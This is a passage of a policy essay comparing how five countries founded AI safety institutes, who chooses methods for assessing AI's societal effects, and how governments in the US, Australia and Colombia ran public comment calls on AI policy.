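The centre's leadership also changed repeatedly. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of starting, and the next one resigned after about three months. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim is plausible but not certain, because it relies on two anonymous former officials and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

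The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and some people think closer ties to the president would bring it more money and influence. They could be right, but staff who answer to the president's office may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses the president or a favoured company, and readers can't tell from a published report what its authors left out.

The centre also stopped publishing its safety reports during the summer, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The pause was temporary, or perhaps only partial, because NIST now lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-August and a draft guide open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Still, nobody outside the government could force the centre to publish. If an act of Congress had required it to publish its results, withholding them would have been illegal. An act would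 have done less to protect the directors, unless it had given them fixed terms.

Raimondo had created the institute with as little consultation as Lutnick used in changing it, so this was not simply a case of a new government capturing a legitimate institute. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which arguably gave Trump a more specific electoral mandate for changing course than Biden had had for founding the institute, although the platform did not mention the institute itself. Because one official could create the institute with an announcement, the next could change it the same way, and supporters of the original version had no procedure to appeal to.

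Congress has since begun to give the centre a firmer basis. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put it into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought that was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody knew the right figure. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

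### South Korea

Of the five countries, only South Korea has a law that names its institute. The government opened the institute on 27 November 2024, inside a state-funded electronics research centre, and formed a consortium with 24 companies, universities and research bodies. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026.

Article 12 of the act says that the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute, and lists its tasks, such as analysing risks and developing ways to evaluate them. A future minister could not delete a task from the list, but because the article says "may", it does not clearly oblige any minister to keep the institute open. The act also requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks and to report the results to the ministry. The ministry enforces these duties, while the institute supplies the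 technical knowledge.

The science committee of Korea's National Assembly held a public hearing on the AI bills in September 2024, mostly with experts. The ministry took comments on the detailed decree under the act in late 2025, a year after the AI safety institute opened. People could therefore comment on how large a model must be before the safety duties apply, but the government did not consult them on whether Korea should have an institute or which harms it should study first.

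The institute survived the change of president in June 2025. This is weak evidence that the act protected it, because the relevant provisions were not yet in force and both presidents wanted Korea to become a leading AI power.

### Japan, India and Australia

Japan did not need a new law because it placed its AI safety institute in an existing body. Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced the institute in December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which has its own statute and already worked on cyber security. Several ministries and agencies steer it jointly. In February 2024 the government was also taking public comments on guidelines for businesses that use AI, but it had not proposed the institute in that consultation. Japan's AI law of 2025 set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister but did not give the institute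 a charter.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a spending programme that the cabinet had approved the year before. The institute is a network rather than a single laboratory, and its central hub works with universities and other research institutions that carry out much of the research. The ministry had discussed the idea with industry and experts in October 2024, so outsiders could argue about the proposed institute before it existed. This seems to be more than the other governments did, but the ministry chose the participants, who were stakeholders rather than members of the public.

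The Indian government was also running an open consultation on a report about AI governance when Vaishnaw made his announcement. British ministers had announced the taskforce that became AISI while people were still replying to a white paper. Officials in all three countries seem to have thought they should consult the public on rules and guidelines, which they regarded as policy, but not on a testing body, which they regarded as administration. That distinction is normal in government, but it means the public isn't consulted on which dangers a testing body tests for.

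Australia took the longest to get from its first consultation to an institute. The government asked for comments on AI regulation in 2023, and in September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and gave people a month to respond. On 25 November 2025, it announced an AI safety institute within the industry department to advise ministers and existing regulators. A week later, in its National AI Plan, it set aside mandatory guardrails and chose to rely mainly on existing laws.

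The Australian government consulted the public on binding rules, then created an institute that could not make them. It may have had good reasons, because an institute can start work sooner than a new regulatory system, and many businesses had argued that existing laws were enough. But the consultation on guardrails was not a consultation on the institute. Supporters of the guardrails might consider the institute a poor substitute, and they had no formal opportunity to say so before ministers decided.

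### The five institutes compared

| Country | Founding instrument | Prior consultation | Outside oversight | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce secretary's decision in 2023, changed by a successor's decision in 2025 | None on the institute | Congress, through budgets and questions; NIST's visiting committee | Tests models under voluntary agreements |
| South Korea | Government decision in 2024, then Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | Hearing on the AI bills; comments on the decree came after the opening | National Assembly, which also fixed the list of tasks | Research and evaluation; the ministry enforces the act |
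| Japan | Government decision in 2024, within an existing agency | Comments on business guidelines, not on the institute | The Diet (parliament), through ministers | Guidance and voluntary testing |
| India | Minister's announcement in 2025, under a cabinet-approved programme | Discussions with industry and experts in 2024 | Parliament, through the minister | Research and guidance |
| Australia | Ministers' announcement in 2025, within a department | Comments on AI rules in 2023 and 2024, not on the institute | Parliament, through the minister | Testing and advice; existing regulators enforce the law |

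Canada's institute, which opened in November 2024, also began as a government decision.

### Does a statute bring the public in?

A founding act would make an informal institute more democratic in one sense, because elected members would debate the institute's duties and could hold ministers to them. The Korean act did this to some extent, but its Article 12 does not require the institute to consult the public about its work. One example out of five is also too few to show what statutes generally do.

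The American bill suggests a similar answer. At its June meeting, the committee discussed the centre's budget and how many technical experts it could hire, which are proper subjects for a legislature. It was also considering a bill on data centres, and Luz Rivas, a Democrat, wanted to add a study of how their energy and water use affects nearby communities. Rivas told the meeting that she didn't offer the amendment because the majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she did. The chairman replied that the committee need not consider every idea. If an elected member of the committee can't get a vote on local people's concerns, those people can hardly rely on the legislative process to raise them.

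Statutes bring in the public when they give a body power to bind others. If Congress let CAISI require tests before release, the centre would normally have to publish its proposed rules, take comments and respond to the significant ones. Korea's ministry took comments on its decree for much the same reason. The European Commission created the EU AI Office by a decision, and the AI Act gave the office its main powers. Its legal role also drew outsiders into its work. Most of these procedures do not apply to institutes without such powers, however much influence they have in practice.

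An institute can still consult voluntarily. CAISI has published an overview, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, of the responses to one of its requests for information. Its current draft guide covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. Anyone may suggest a better way to measure how much a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, but CAISI is not asking which tasks it should worry about. Congress could make it ask by adding a sentence or two to the bill, requiring the centre to publish a draft programme of work each year and answer the comments it receives.

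## Who chooses the methods for assessing effects on society

A societal impact assessment is a structured method for judging how an AI system affects people, groups and institutions. Governments mostly leave the choice of method to specialists. When they invite comments, they tend to ask questions as narrow as those about uplift in the American draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

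Choosing a method is partly a policy decision, because it settles which harms count, whom the assessors ask and what they accept as evidence. Suppose a welfare office wants to know whether its new chatbot is harming claimants. Engineers could put 500 questions to it, check the answers against the rules and find that 97% are right. Researchers could interview people who had abandoned their claims and find that people with poor English gave up before they got an answer. Both findings would be correct, but a minister who had commissioned only the engineers' test would see no reason to act.

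### Experiments and surveys at AISI

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) covers three kinds of effect on society: political persuasion and information-seeking, emotional dependence, and the use of AI agents in critical sectors such as finance. AISI looks for effects "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves out more diffuse economic and environmental ones. The report also omits bias, because ministers removed it from AISI's remit in 2025. A laboratory has good reasons to avoid questions it can't answer with experiments, and a rise in unemployment is very hard to trace to a particular model. But job losses were high on the list of harms in the Bletchley open letter, and AISI leaves them out because of the kind of evidence it prefers.

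To study persuasion, AISI measured people's political attitudes before and after they talked to a model. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model to persuade made a bigger difference than making it larger. This training also tended to make models less accurate. AISI then surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In a separate experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot were about as well informed afterward as people who searched the internet.

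Reading only the persuasion experiments would probably alarm a minister, while reading only the comparison with internet search would reassure them. To its credit, AISI published both and noted that other researchers had found larger effects on misinformation.

Thousands of members of the public have been subjects in this research, but AISI's staff and their academic partners choose the questions. The institute does not appear to have put a draft of its societal research programme out for comment. It acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies until that report. It still withholds details of its methods for high-risk tests, which is sensible for tests involving bioweapons, but it is more open about its social research.

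### ARIA and the arithmetic of risk

NIST began its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme, or ARIA, in 2024. It is unrelated to the British research agency of the same name that Clifford chairs. According to Technical.ly, about 20 people, including social scientists and statisticians, were to work on the programme, none full-time. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. Each application had to do at least one of three tasks: discuss a television series without spoilers, plan a meal or plan a trip.

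The assessment had four steps:

1. In model testing, NIST put a fixed list of prompts to the application, such as a request for a hamburger recipe that takes account of a nut allergy.
2. In red teaming, testers tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by including a prohibited ingredient.
3. In field testing, people used the application to plan a meal of their own, for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire.
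4. Annotators labelled the conversations, and NIST combined their labels with the testers' answers into a risk score from 0 to 10.

The three tasks stand in for more serious ones. Keeping a plot twist secret represents protecting private or dangerous information, and respecting a diet represents avoiding harms from personalisation, such as bias. In choosing these tasks, NIST assumes that respecting a vegetarian's diet has something in common with treating ethnic minorities fairly, but it is debatable whether an application that does the first will also do the second.

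These are example scores that NIST (2025) published for three applications, with higher numbers meaning more risk:

| Test | Meal planner | TV spoilers | Trip planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 6.30 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Red teaming | 3.39 | 3.55 | 2.88 |
| Field testing | 2.80 | 4.29 | 2.36 |
| Overall | 6.30 | 4.29 | 2.88 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because their tasks differ. But each application's own results also differed sharply between tests. The meal planner did badly on the fixed prompts and fairly well with people planning their own meals. The television application did best on the fixed prompts and worst with real users.

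In all three columns, the overall score equals the highest of the three results above it. This rule is cautious, since one bad result is enough to give an application a bad score. With the same application and data, the meal planner would have scored 4.16 if NIST had taken the average, and 2.80 if it had counted only field testing.

There is a similar choice one level down, where the figures for red teaming and field testing are simple averages of the annotators' score and the testers' own. In field testing, users of the television application rated its risk at 5.00, while the annotators rated it at 3.58. For the other two applications, users rated the risk lower than the annotators did. Giving the two groups equal weight is a decision about how much a user's experience should count relative to a trained observer's opinion. NIST plans to explore other weightings.

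The ARIA team chose the impacts for the pilot, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, and later versions will let agencies and industries adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk. The people who would bear the risk cannot adjust them. NIST does not seem to have sought public comment on the pilot's design, though it has said that the programme's research community could help extend it to effects on the workforce. ARIA tests finished applications, so it assesses a frontier model only when someone has built an application on it. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations, which will help other organisations make these choices themselves.

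### Assessments of particular uses

Canada, the European Union and the Council of Europe have adopted a different kind of method, in which an organisation answers a set of questions about an AI system it wants to use, usually before deploying it.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is the oldest of the three. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the federal government, posted drafts online in 2018 and invited comments. Federal departments must complete the assessment before they automate all or part of a decision about people outside government, such as a visa application. Officials answer about a hundred questions on the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers are scored for risk, and the total places the system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. Departments must publish the results.

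Officials also earn points for measures that reduce risk, including consulting outside groups. A department that earns at least 80% of these points may cut its risk score by 15%. A system at 54% of the maximum risk score would then fall to about 46%, moving from level III, where a human must make the final decision, to level II, where the software may make it. Consultation can therefore help a department qualify for lighter rules even if everyone it consulted opposed the system.

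The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a fundamental rights impact assessment that was not in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The European Parliament added it in 2023 after civil society groups campaigned for it. Parliament's version would have required most organisations to involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible, and to give the bodies they consulted six weeks to respond. In the final law, involving affected groups is only a suggestion in the preamble.

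The duty falls on public bodies, on private providers of public services, and on companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who could be harmed and how, which people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The duty was to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone it along with other rules for high-risk systems. Developers of frontier models have separate duties concerning systemic risks.

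HUDERIA is a method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the Council of Europe, the 46-country human rights organisation, adopted it in November 2024, building on work by David Leslie and others at the Alan Turing Institute. Assessors first analyse the setting in which people will use the system. They then plan how to engage those it may affect, and judge each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would reach, how reversible it is and how likely it is. Finally, they draw up a plan to reduce the harms, and repeat the assessment as circumstances change.

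HUDERIA gives affected people the largest role of the three because engaging them is a separate stage, but no government has to use it. HUDERIA accompanies a treaty on AI that Britain has signed but not ratified. In *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law urged the British government to ratify the treaty.

| Method | Who designed it | Draft open to comment | Role of affected people | Reach |
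|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's societal research | Its staff and academic partners | Apparently not | Subjects of surveys and experiments | Frontier models directly |
| ARIA | NIST staff | Apparently not | Testers who answer set questions | Applications, some built on frontier models |
| Canada's questionnaire | Treasury Board Secretariat | Yes | Consultation earns points but is optional | Federal decisions about people |
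| EU rights assessment | Parliament and member governments | Through the legislative process | Suggested in the preamble | High-risk uses by certain organisations |
| HUDERIA | Researchers, then governments in committee | Observers took part; apparently no open call | A separate stage, but voluntary | In principle any system, judged in its setting |

Specialists design the methods that assess frontier models directly, while the methods that give outsiders more of a role assess particular uses of AI. For example, a Canadian who worries about an automated visa decision can read a published assessment, but someone who worries that the newest chatbots are making teenagers lonelier depends on AISI or a similar body choosing to study that.

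### What the human rights committee wants assessed

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in September 2026 that British regulators cannot test an AI system before its release, or block the release if they think the risks are unacceptable. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's summary of its report, adds that the relevant laws apply mainly when someone uses a system, so responsibility falls on users rather than designers. An employer who buys software that flags staff for discipline is responsible for its effects, though only the developer may know how it works.

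The committee also found that people are often unaware that AI has affected them. This is a serious problem for any assessment that relies on complaints, because people rarely complain about a system they have not noticed.

The MPs and peers want everyone in the supply chain to check for risks to human rights, with heavier duties for those who can do more harm. They also want high-risk systems to need approval in advance. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they suggest the EU's AI Act as a starting point for these duties. Some uses would be illegal, and the government would consult the public on the exact list. Rijo reports that the committee would also ban very powerful systems that might cause widespread harm and evade human control. A consultation on that ban would let the public comment on a limit for frontier AI itself, which none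 of the methods above allows. It would also help define acceptable risk, as Byrne's committee has asked someone to do.

The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with academics, campaigners, companies, regulators and the minister. It does not list people harmed by AI among its witnesses, so it seems to have learned about their experiences mostly from organisations that speak for them.

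### One chatbot judged two ways

Two careful methods of assessing emotional reliance on chatbots can give very different results. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used both an expert benchmark and a long trial with users. Several of the researchers work at AISI.

For the benchmark, the researchers wrote a rubric for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model, GPT-4.1, score the answers from 1 to 10. The average score rose by almost one point a year.

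For the trial, researchers added a mathematical adjustment to the internal workings of an open model, which let them vary its behaviour on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (extremely warm). Each of 2,028 British adults then talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the trial, people's attachment to the chatbot peaked at +0.5. At +1, the warmest version, they found it less appealing and grew less attached to it. Someone with only the benchmark would assume that the warmest version was the most dangerous. If a regulator had set a limit on the benchmark just below that version, it would have approved the +0.5 version, which people were sad to lose. The typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3, close to the peak.

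The length of the trial mattered as much as the presence of users. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to four points, but people had become sadder when conversations ended. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The team estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. The warm versions brought no measurable benefit to mental health or social life.

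A single afternoon with users would have shown that they found the AI charming, but not that they became attached to it. A field test like the one in NIST's pilot has the same limitation, because each session paired one person with one application, and dissatisfied users apparently pushed the risk score up. If the test were applied unchanged to a companion chatbot, it would probably give a good score to the moderately warm version that worried Kirk and colleagues. This is a reason to review NIST's questions before reusing them, not a criticism of the pilot, since NIST designed them for meal planners and trip planners.

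The benchmark has advantages too. It covered 100 models, whereas the trial took a month to test versions of a single model far smaller than the best available. By the time a trial like this ends, many people will have moved on to newer chatbots. A sensible institute would use the benchmark to decide which models to try on people, and the trials to find out which benchmark scores should cause concern.

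Neither method gave users a say in whether attachment is bad. Participants reported how sad they felt, and the researchers treated sadness as a possible sign of dependence. Someone who is housebound might accept that sadness in return for daily company. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) comes somewhat closer to users' own judgements because its researchers interviewed users as well as tracking changes in their social media posts. In AISI's survey, a third of British adults had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, so researchers could ask many users for their views.

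### Letting the public attack the models

Public red teaming gives outsiders a more active role. In August 2023, the White House supported an event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where more than 2,000 people tried to make models from the leading developers misbehave. In the Adversarial Nibbler competition, volunteers looked for prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. In early 2024, the AI Democracy Projects had specialists test five leading models on election questions. At an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, participants attacked models and discussed how AI could affect Black communities.

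Researchers who have studied these events distinguish two uses of public feedback. Instrumental feedback improves the product. For example, a volunteer finds a prompt that produces a racist image, the finding goes into a dataset, and engineers adjust the model. Deliberative feedback is part of public oversight. People use the same image to argue about what companies should test for and who should be held responsible when the companies fail.

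Companies have an interest in instrumental participation, which can make a model safer within weeks. But the company still decides which outputs count as failures and which are worth fixing. The DEF CON organisers wrote the challenges beforehand, so participants mostly looked for faults that someone had already thought of. People at a hacker conference are also an unusual sample of the public. Their discoveries are useful as proof that a failure can happen, but are weak evidence of how often it happens to everyone else.

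Discussion can reveal harms that a list of challenges leaves out, as the Tulsa organisers seem to have hoped, but it takes longer and its results are harder for engineers to use. As a simple compromise, NIST asked the red teamers in its pilot, after their attacks, whether they had produced anything harmful outside the assigned scenario, and gave them space to describe it.

### The legibility trap

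Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that such spaces are rare and that their absence explains why consultation so often changes nothing, a problem they call the "legibility trap". The idea comes from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify society into categories that officials can administer. An agency has to document participation to prove that it took place, and it fixes the categories before the first meeting. The categories have room for attendance figures and preferences about data security but not for "Do not build this", so the agency can leave that objection out of the record and still truthfully report that it consulted the community.

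Pandey and Saxena tested this on 22 documents from three American cases:

- **Allegheny County, Pennsylvania**, introduced software in 2016 that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. Officials reported six community meetings, but the stakeholders they named were caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. Affected families do not appear as participants in any of the documents, and nor does their objection that the software treats poverty as a sign of danger.
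- **Detroit** signed a contract for police facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Residents later protested at council hearings that the city was using a racially biased technology on a mostly Black population. The council extended the contract in 2020, and one member explained the vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every possible tool. A 2021 law requires hearings on new surveillance technology, with an exception for emergencies that the police define.
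- **Oakland, California**, did better. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a citizens' privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police of withholding documents it had asked for.

Unlike the other two, Oakland had a legal power to refuse, a reviewing body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reports. Pandey and Saxena conclude that better record-keeping cannot free an agency from the trap if the categories stay the same. They want agencies to publish dissent, including demands not to deploy a system.

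The argument is persuasive about Allegheny, where the documents clearly show professionals replacing families. It is weaker as a general law, because documents cannot show what officials took from a meeting but never wrote down, and three local cases from one country provide little evidence about how an institute tests frontier models. The theory is also hard to refute, since Detroit's failure counts as confirmation and Oakland's partial success counts as the trap moving elsewhere. Pandey and Saxena do say that a well-designed process that gave a community real control without outside legal authority would prove them wrong, and that they found none.

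The Detroit case also supports a less dramatic explanation, that the council understood the objection and voted the other way. A new category on a form would not have changed the vote, though a legal power to refuse might have.

The Canadian questionnaire, with its points for consultation, fits the theory better than any of the three cases, though Pandey and Saxena do not discuss it.

### Comparable and checkable

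A strong argument for standard methods is that without fixed questions, nobody can tell whether one system is safer than another, or whether this year's models are worse than last year's. Kirk and colleagues could detect the rise in relationship-seeking only because they gave every model the same prompts and used the same rubric. If a hundred towns each held their own discussion of chatbots, the results might be richer, but they would not show a trend. NIST also argues that shared tasks, data and metrics lower the cost of research, which matters to a university that cannot afford to develop its own tests.

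Fixed methods also make cheating harder, because an agency that can choose its questions after seeing the answers will be tempted to choose flattering ones. NIST published its prompts, questionnaires and scores, so outsiders can work out that the overall score in its examples matches the worst of the three test scores, and object. The minutes of a public meeting rarely give outsiders enough information to do this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith".

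This defence requires publication, and governments do not always publish. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing how well models can hack. The White House later declined to hand over key documents about what seems to be the same framework, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some details of a hacking test should stay secret, but outsiders need to be able to read a standard to check it.

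Comparability also requires only that everyone use the same method, whoever writes it. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. Meta, which develops AI models, bought a 49% stake in the test's publisher, Scale, in 2025. If a company partly owned by an AI developer can help write the government's tests, it is hard to argue that public involvement would compromise them.

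The public could help choose assessment methods without having to write chemistry questions. A citizens' panel could decide how much weight to give users' experiences relative to annotators' labels, or whether one bad result should be enough to fail an application. NIST could then apply the panel's decisions to every system in the same way.

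## Government calls for public comment in four countries

Governments that want to hear from more than their usual advisers mostly publish a call for comments. In October 2025, Aaronson and Moreno compared three such calls, from the United States on open-weight models, Australia on responsible AI, and Colombia on a roadmap for adopting AI. They concluded that officials had not really listened. Canada, which they did not cover, was running a far larger consultation that month, and civil society groups were already protesting it.

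### Five questions about three calls

Aaronson and Moreno asked the same five questions about each country:

1. How and when did the government approach its citizens?
2. What background material did it give them?
3. Did it try to reach a broad range of people?
4. Who responded?
5. Is there evidence that officials used the responses?

They then listed all the respondents and grouped them by how they described themselves or their organisations. Finally, they placed each government on the IAP2 scale, to which they added two steps above "consult", called "acknowledge" and "responsive".

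The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, ran the American call in early 2024 because Biden's executive order required it. Aaronson and Moreno counted 326 submissions. Australia's industry department received 510 in 2023 and published 447, since some were confidential. Colombia's science ministry received 73 in early 2024.

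| Respondents | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 161 (36%) | 1 (1%) |
| Firms | 30 (9%) | 106 (24%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities, research bodies and think tanks | 25 (8%) | 66 (15%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profits | 17 (5%) | 65 (15%) | 3 (4%) |
| Business associations | 9 (3%) | 30 (7%) | No such category |
| Government | 0 | 5 (1%) | 8 (11%) |
| Other | 4 (1%) | 14 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
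| Total in the breakdown | 326 | 447 | 73 |
| Submissions per million people | About 1 | About 19 | About 1.4 |

The counts come from the paper's tables, which conflict with its text in places. The last row uses all 510 Australian submissions and rough populations of 340 million, 27 million and 53 million.

The Colombian column is hard to compare with the other two. The ministry's online form asked for people's sector, expertise, ethnicity and disabilities, so a professor who answered as a private citizen probably counts as "academia". In the United States, a third of the individuals were anonymous. Many of the rest had a direct stake in the subject as computer scientists, engineers, artists or teachers. They were self-selected, but most don't seem to be the policy insiders whom Aaronson and Moreno expect to dominate such calls.

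### What the three governments did

None of the governments advertised widely. American officials announced the call in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the Federal Register, and left it open for about a month. The Colombian call lasted nine days. The ministry posted about it on social media five days before it closed and did not attach the draft roadmap, which one respondent had trouble finding.

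Australia made more effort to consult the public. Its call was open for two months, and officials also held 11 roundtables and an online town hall, with 549 participants in all. Some of the interest may have come from the Robodebt scandal, in which the government unlawfully used an automated system to demand money back from welfare recipients. A royal commission published its report on the scandal while the call was open.

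The background material mostly suited people who already knew the subject. NTIA listed nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents concentrated on one or two. The Australian department's discussion paper linked to further reading but assumed some knowledge of AI governance.

The official responses differed more. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the call closed. The ministry wrote that citizens' comments had improved the document, but it kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes. When Moreno asked how it had used the comments, the ministry replied that its technical team had carefully analysed them and incorporated the relevant ones.

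The Australian government took more than five months to publish an interim response, which summarized the comments it had received and set out what it would do. Its commitments included a temporary expert group to help design guardrails for AI. The government responded to suggestions from an anonymous individual as well as from Salesforce and the Insurance Council of Australia, which shows that an open call can give individuals the same hearing as large companies.

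Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless gave all three governments the same grade, judging that each had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public but that none had been responsive. This seems unfair to Australia and generous to Colombia. Australia reported how public input had influenced it, as "consult" requires, and could name something it had done as a result. Colombia only asserted that the input had influenced it. However, the Australian government set aside mandatory guardrails less than two years after its interim response, so the change did not last.

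### Does low turnout mean that a call failed?

Aaronson and Moreno treat the small numbers as part of the evidence that these consultations failed. They are right if the purpose was to find out what the public thinks.

The American comments would have been misleading as a poll. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025), an earlier study of the same call, found that most respondents supported open-source AI but worried about its risks. It also cites a 2023 online YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23% supported making powerful AI models open source, 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. Poll answers about an unfamiliar subject depend heavily on how the pollster explains it, but opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one, which is hard to reconcile with the comments.

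Officials can read comments for facts and arguments instead of counting them, and for that purpose one good comment is enough. Biden's order had asked for the views of companies, academics, civil society and "other stakeholders", so NTIA's task was closer to collecting arguments than to measuring opinion.

By that standard, the American call did fairly well. The endnotes to NTIA's final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), cite comments that support different conclusions. OpenAI said it had been able to cut off state-backed hackers only because they were using models on its own servers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described an open biology model that someone had adapted with data on viruses that infect humans within a month of the model's release. Thorn, a child protection group, wrote about sexual images of children. Databricks,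 a software company, thought the benefits of open models outweighed the added risks even at the frontier.

A small response does harm when it leaves out people who know something that no other respondent will mention. Aaronson found that very few people with an indirect stake, such as consumers, responded to NTIA's call for comment. Someone who had received a false debt notice under Australia's Robodebt scheme could have told officials there how hard it was to challenge, and more comments from software companies could not have replaced that account. Aaronson and Moreno's breakdown of respondents is therefore more useful than the turnout figures, though it would be more useful if it showed what experience people had rather than what kind of organisation they worked for.

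Low turnout also limits what a government can claim afterwards, because seventy-three comments may improve a roadmap but add almost nothing to its input legitimacy. Aaronson and Moreno cite figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, showing that only 32% of people in its member states think it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### One argument from comment to report

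Aaronson compared the American process to talking to a brick wall and wrote that NTIA's final report gave no details of the public response. Readers can check this by following one argument.

On 27 March 2024, the day the call closed, 21 researchers sent NTIA a joint comment, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). The signatories, including Alondra Nelson, wrote in a personal capacity and argued that the government should look at *marginal risk*, the extra danger from an open model compared with closed models or older technology such as search engines.

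Restricting an open model that can explain how to write a convincing scam email prevents very little fraud if a closed chatbot will do the same and scammers can already copy good examples from the internet. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), sent two days earlier, made the same point about disinformation.

The researchers proposed five steps for assessing marginal risk: identifying the threat, establishing which attacks and defences already exist, looking for evidence of added risk, considering how well society could adapt, and stating the remaining uncertainties. When they applied these steps to published research on seven kinds of misuse, they found a persuasive case for added risk in only one, sexual images of children. Their own preliminary work suggested that the added risk was also considerable for intimate images made without consent. They told NTIA that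 there was too little evidence for a decisive recommendation, that the government should fund more research, and that the best place to intervene might be downstream of the model.

Four months later, NTIA published a report with much the same structure. The agency defined marginal risk in nearly the same way, with search engines as an example, and wrote that commenters "generally agreed" with this approach. An endnote quotes 17 comments in support, including the researchers' own. NTIA concluded that the evidence was not strong enough to justify restrictions on open models or to rule out such restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act, and noted that in many cases the most effective measures would be downstream of the model's weights.

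So Aaronson's charge is too strong. NTIA quoted dozens of comments by name, wrote that its findings were "based in large part" on the feedback, and gave its own count, 332. But most of the evidence is in endnotes that few members of the public will read, and officials did not explain which arguments they had rejected and why.

It is harder to tell whether the comment changed anything. NTIA had already asked about marginal risks in its request, and it asked again at an event in Washington while the call was still open. Some of the signatories had also set out their framework in a paper a month before, which the final report cites separately. NTIA never published a draft, so nobody can compare its position before and after. The comments probably strengthened an idea that officials already found attractive, and supplied the evidence that there was little research on most of the risks.

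NTIA also went beyond what the researchers had asked for. It kept restrictions on open models as an option, and added the condition that they apply only to new models that pose more risk than those already in circulation, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. In an appendix sketching how officials might decide when to act, it suggests that if someone with a specialised master's degree could use a model to make a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the model or the materials.

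That is a simple example of a risk threshold, and NTIA wanted subject-matter experts to maintain the actual thresholds. The public had no part in deciding how much danger was acceptable, just as it had no part in setting the companies' thresholds after Seoul. Six months later, Trump rescinded the order that had commissioned the report.

### Canada's thirty-day sprint

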